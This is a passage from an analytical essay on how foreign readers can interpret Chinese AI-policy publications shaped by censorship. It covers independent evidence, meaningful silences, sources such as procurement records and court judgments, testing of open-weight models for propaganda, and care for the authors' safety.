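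Repeated evidence adds weight only if it is independent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem exists, and that each of ten publishers would have a separate 5% chance of mentioning it if it did. Silence from all ten would lower the reader's estimate to about 37%. But if all ten are silent because of the same rule, the other nine silences add nothing to the first, and the estimate stays near 49%. Similarly, praise for a policy from two publishers counts as one piece of evidence if their staff wrote the policy together.

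Readers can improve on invented numbers by choosing several policies that later turned out well or badly and looking up what the publisher wrote about each when it came out. Even ten cases would show whether the publisher praised the good policies more than the bad ones, though it is often hard to judge how a policy turned out.

The 89% figure assumes that criticism could harm its publisher. Lawyers call such a remark a statement against interest and trust it more because of the risk to the speaker. The reader should ask who might be angry about a criticism and who might benefit from it. When a safety group writes that a rule doesn't cover biological risks, it may annoy a ministry, but it also makes the case for its own work. A criticism may also repeat what senior officials have already said. In either case, the publisher might well criticize even a fairly strong policy, as in the fifth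 row of the table.

When a publisher says nothing about a subject, the reader should check whether it used to cover that subject. A missing table that appeared in earlier editions is much better evidence of legal or political limits than silence on a subject the publisher has never covered. But even a sudden gap may have an ordinary cause, such as an employee leaving or a new page limit.

### Two errors to avoid

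The first error is to treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. If a foundation ranked China's AI problems by the number of pages on each in reports from Beijing, police use of AI would come near the bottom. The ranking would mostly reflect what is safe to publish, and the foundation would then fund work on problems that already get attention.

The second error is to reject a checkable claim because of its source. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers had linked civilian AI systems from Baidu and another company to military applications. Pekingnology, which has close ties to the party-state, published a rebuttal claiming that the story had cost Baidu HK$36 billion in market value. Wagner and his co-compilers noted that Pekingnology had an interest in defending Baidu, but still found merit in its argument. They thought the researchers had asked the models for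 advice on military situations, not connected them to weapons systems. A reader who dismissed the rebuttal because of its source would have kept believing the more dramatic version.

Some American commentary comes close to recommending this error. The American radio station WHMI quoted Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute as saying that an honest conversation about AI safety "requires filtering any foreign influence". Lyman was discussing who funds campaigns about AI, which is reasonable to want to know, and did not mention Concordia AI in the remarks. But filtering out Concordia AI would also remove evidence that supports American skeptics, including its reports that safety related to loss of control had stagnated.

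### Where to look for closed subjects

Government purchasing notices are among the best sources on surveillance and military AI, because agencies publish them to attract bidders and have little reason to impress foreigners. CSET's 2021 report *Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020. The main weakness of these records is that they leave out secret purchases. A notice also shows what an agency wanted to buy, but not whether the system worked or how officers used it. Readers abroad should search these records themselves instead of asking someone in China, because collecting police or military contracts could get that person into trouble under the espionage law.

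Court judgments can show what officials punish in practice. A verdict may describe how police identified someone or which post led to an arrest. But decisions can disappear from the courts' online database, as those for picking quarrels did, and the courts never published many others. A search that finds no cases therefore doesn't prove that there were none.

Chinese-language originals show what a summary left out. Readers without Chinese can use several translation projects, including CSET's collection, China Law Translate and ChinAI, which has a searchable archive. But these projects are selective. ChinAI's subscribers help choose which article it translates each week, so dull but important documents may not get chosen. Archives of deleted material are selective in a different way. The China Media Project linked to a deleted WeChat article that complained about how little attention serious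 floods in Hunan were getting. The article was preserved in the 404 Archive of China Digital Times, a site run from the United States. Even with the text, the China Media Project couldn't tell whether the state or the market was to blame for the lack of attention.

People abroad can test political controls on Chinese models directly, because many developers release the weights. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* examines propaganda in Chinese models and includes its testing method, so others can repeat the work. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* mentions a Ugandan chatbot, built on an Alibaba model, that echoed Beijing's views of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Such tests show how a model answers, but not whether a regulator required the answer, the developer chose it or it came from the training text. Results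 can also change with the language of the question and the version of the model.

Exiles and foreign researchers can publish findings that people in Beijing can't. The Human Rights Foundation and the research firm Strategy Risks documented 3,000 papers that two Chinese AI laboratories with ties to the surveillance system had written with partners including leading Western universities. The foundation is an advocacy group, and a paper co-written with such a laboratory may have nothing to do with surveillance, so the most useful part of their work is the list of papers, which readers can judge for themselves.

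Exiles' knowledge of Chinese institutions may be out of date, and they may stay quiet to protect relatives in China. Foreign researchers can also lose access to the country. In 2021 China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, along with other European targets. Sanctions like these make it harder for critics to check their own claims.

### What publishers could disclose

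Messingschlager proposes that China scholars add an access-and-constraint statement to their work, like the data availability notes in scientific papers. In it, they would briefly describe which sources they could use, which were closed, how they conducted interviews, and whether they withheld details for safety. Readers could then distinguish the absence of a problem from a lack of evidence about it. He doesn't want full disclosure, which he says would often be unethical.

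His proposal is for European China studies, where a scholar who writes "the archive was closed to me" risks being refused a future visa. A Beijing publisher who wrote "we left out censorship because Chinese law makes it dangerous to discuss" would be criticizing the censors, who reliably remove such criticism. Even a factual statement could cause harm, because if it mentioned that an official's interview had been withheld, the authorities would learn that an official had talked.

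A statement about constraints would also be hard to interpret. A publisher under pressure might write that it faced none, and readers would then trust it more than if it had written nothing. If a publisher dropped its usual statement one year, the omission would alarm readers, but officials could notice it just as easily.

Beijing publishers have safer ways to help readers that don't require mentioning censorship. They could state a report's scope without explaining it, for example by writing that the report "does not cover government use of AI". They could publish the rules for each count and keep old versions online. For model tests, they could state how many results they left out and whether any developer saw the text first. They could also list their funders and clients, unless naming a foreign funder would expose someone to the police. Most of these steps would be good practice in any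 country.

A foreign co-author could publish a fuller statement abroad. But the authorities could still blame the Chinese partner, so the partner should decide whether to publish it. Foreign libraries and universities can help at much less risk to people in China by saving dated copies of policies and reports. Messingschlager recommends shared collections of such copies, which make later deletions visible.

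### What readers owe the authors

A Concordia AI employee's denial that the government censors the group's reports should hardly change a reader's belief, because the employee would probably deny it whether or not it was true. Admitting to censorship could put the employee in danger, even abroad, since Gao Shanwen made his remarks about growth in Washington.

A reader can more safely and usefully ask how the group chose its 28 key research teams, or why a test from last year's report is missing. If an author avoids a question, the reader should let it drop. Private remarks should stay private, which includes keeping them out of chatbots and shared meeting notes. Cross-checking can also expose people. Messingschlager warns that combining sources can make someone identifiable, for instance when an analyst matches an unnamed official in one report to a list of attendees in another.

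A foreign analyst can also do harm by publicly praising an author as brave for hiding an attack on the CAC in a mild sentence. The praise exposes the author if the analyst has guessed right and creates a false suspicion otherwise. It is better to quote the sentence and comment only on its literal meaning.

Readers who observe these duties can still criticize a report. Messingschlager insists that care for people in China must not become a reason to abandon whole subjects. Readers abroad can dispute Concordia AI's figures and publish what they find about police AI in purchasing records, but they shouldn't ask someone in Beijing to confirm their findings.
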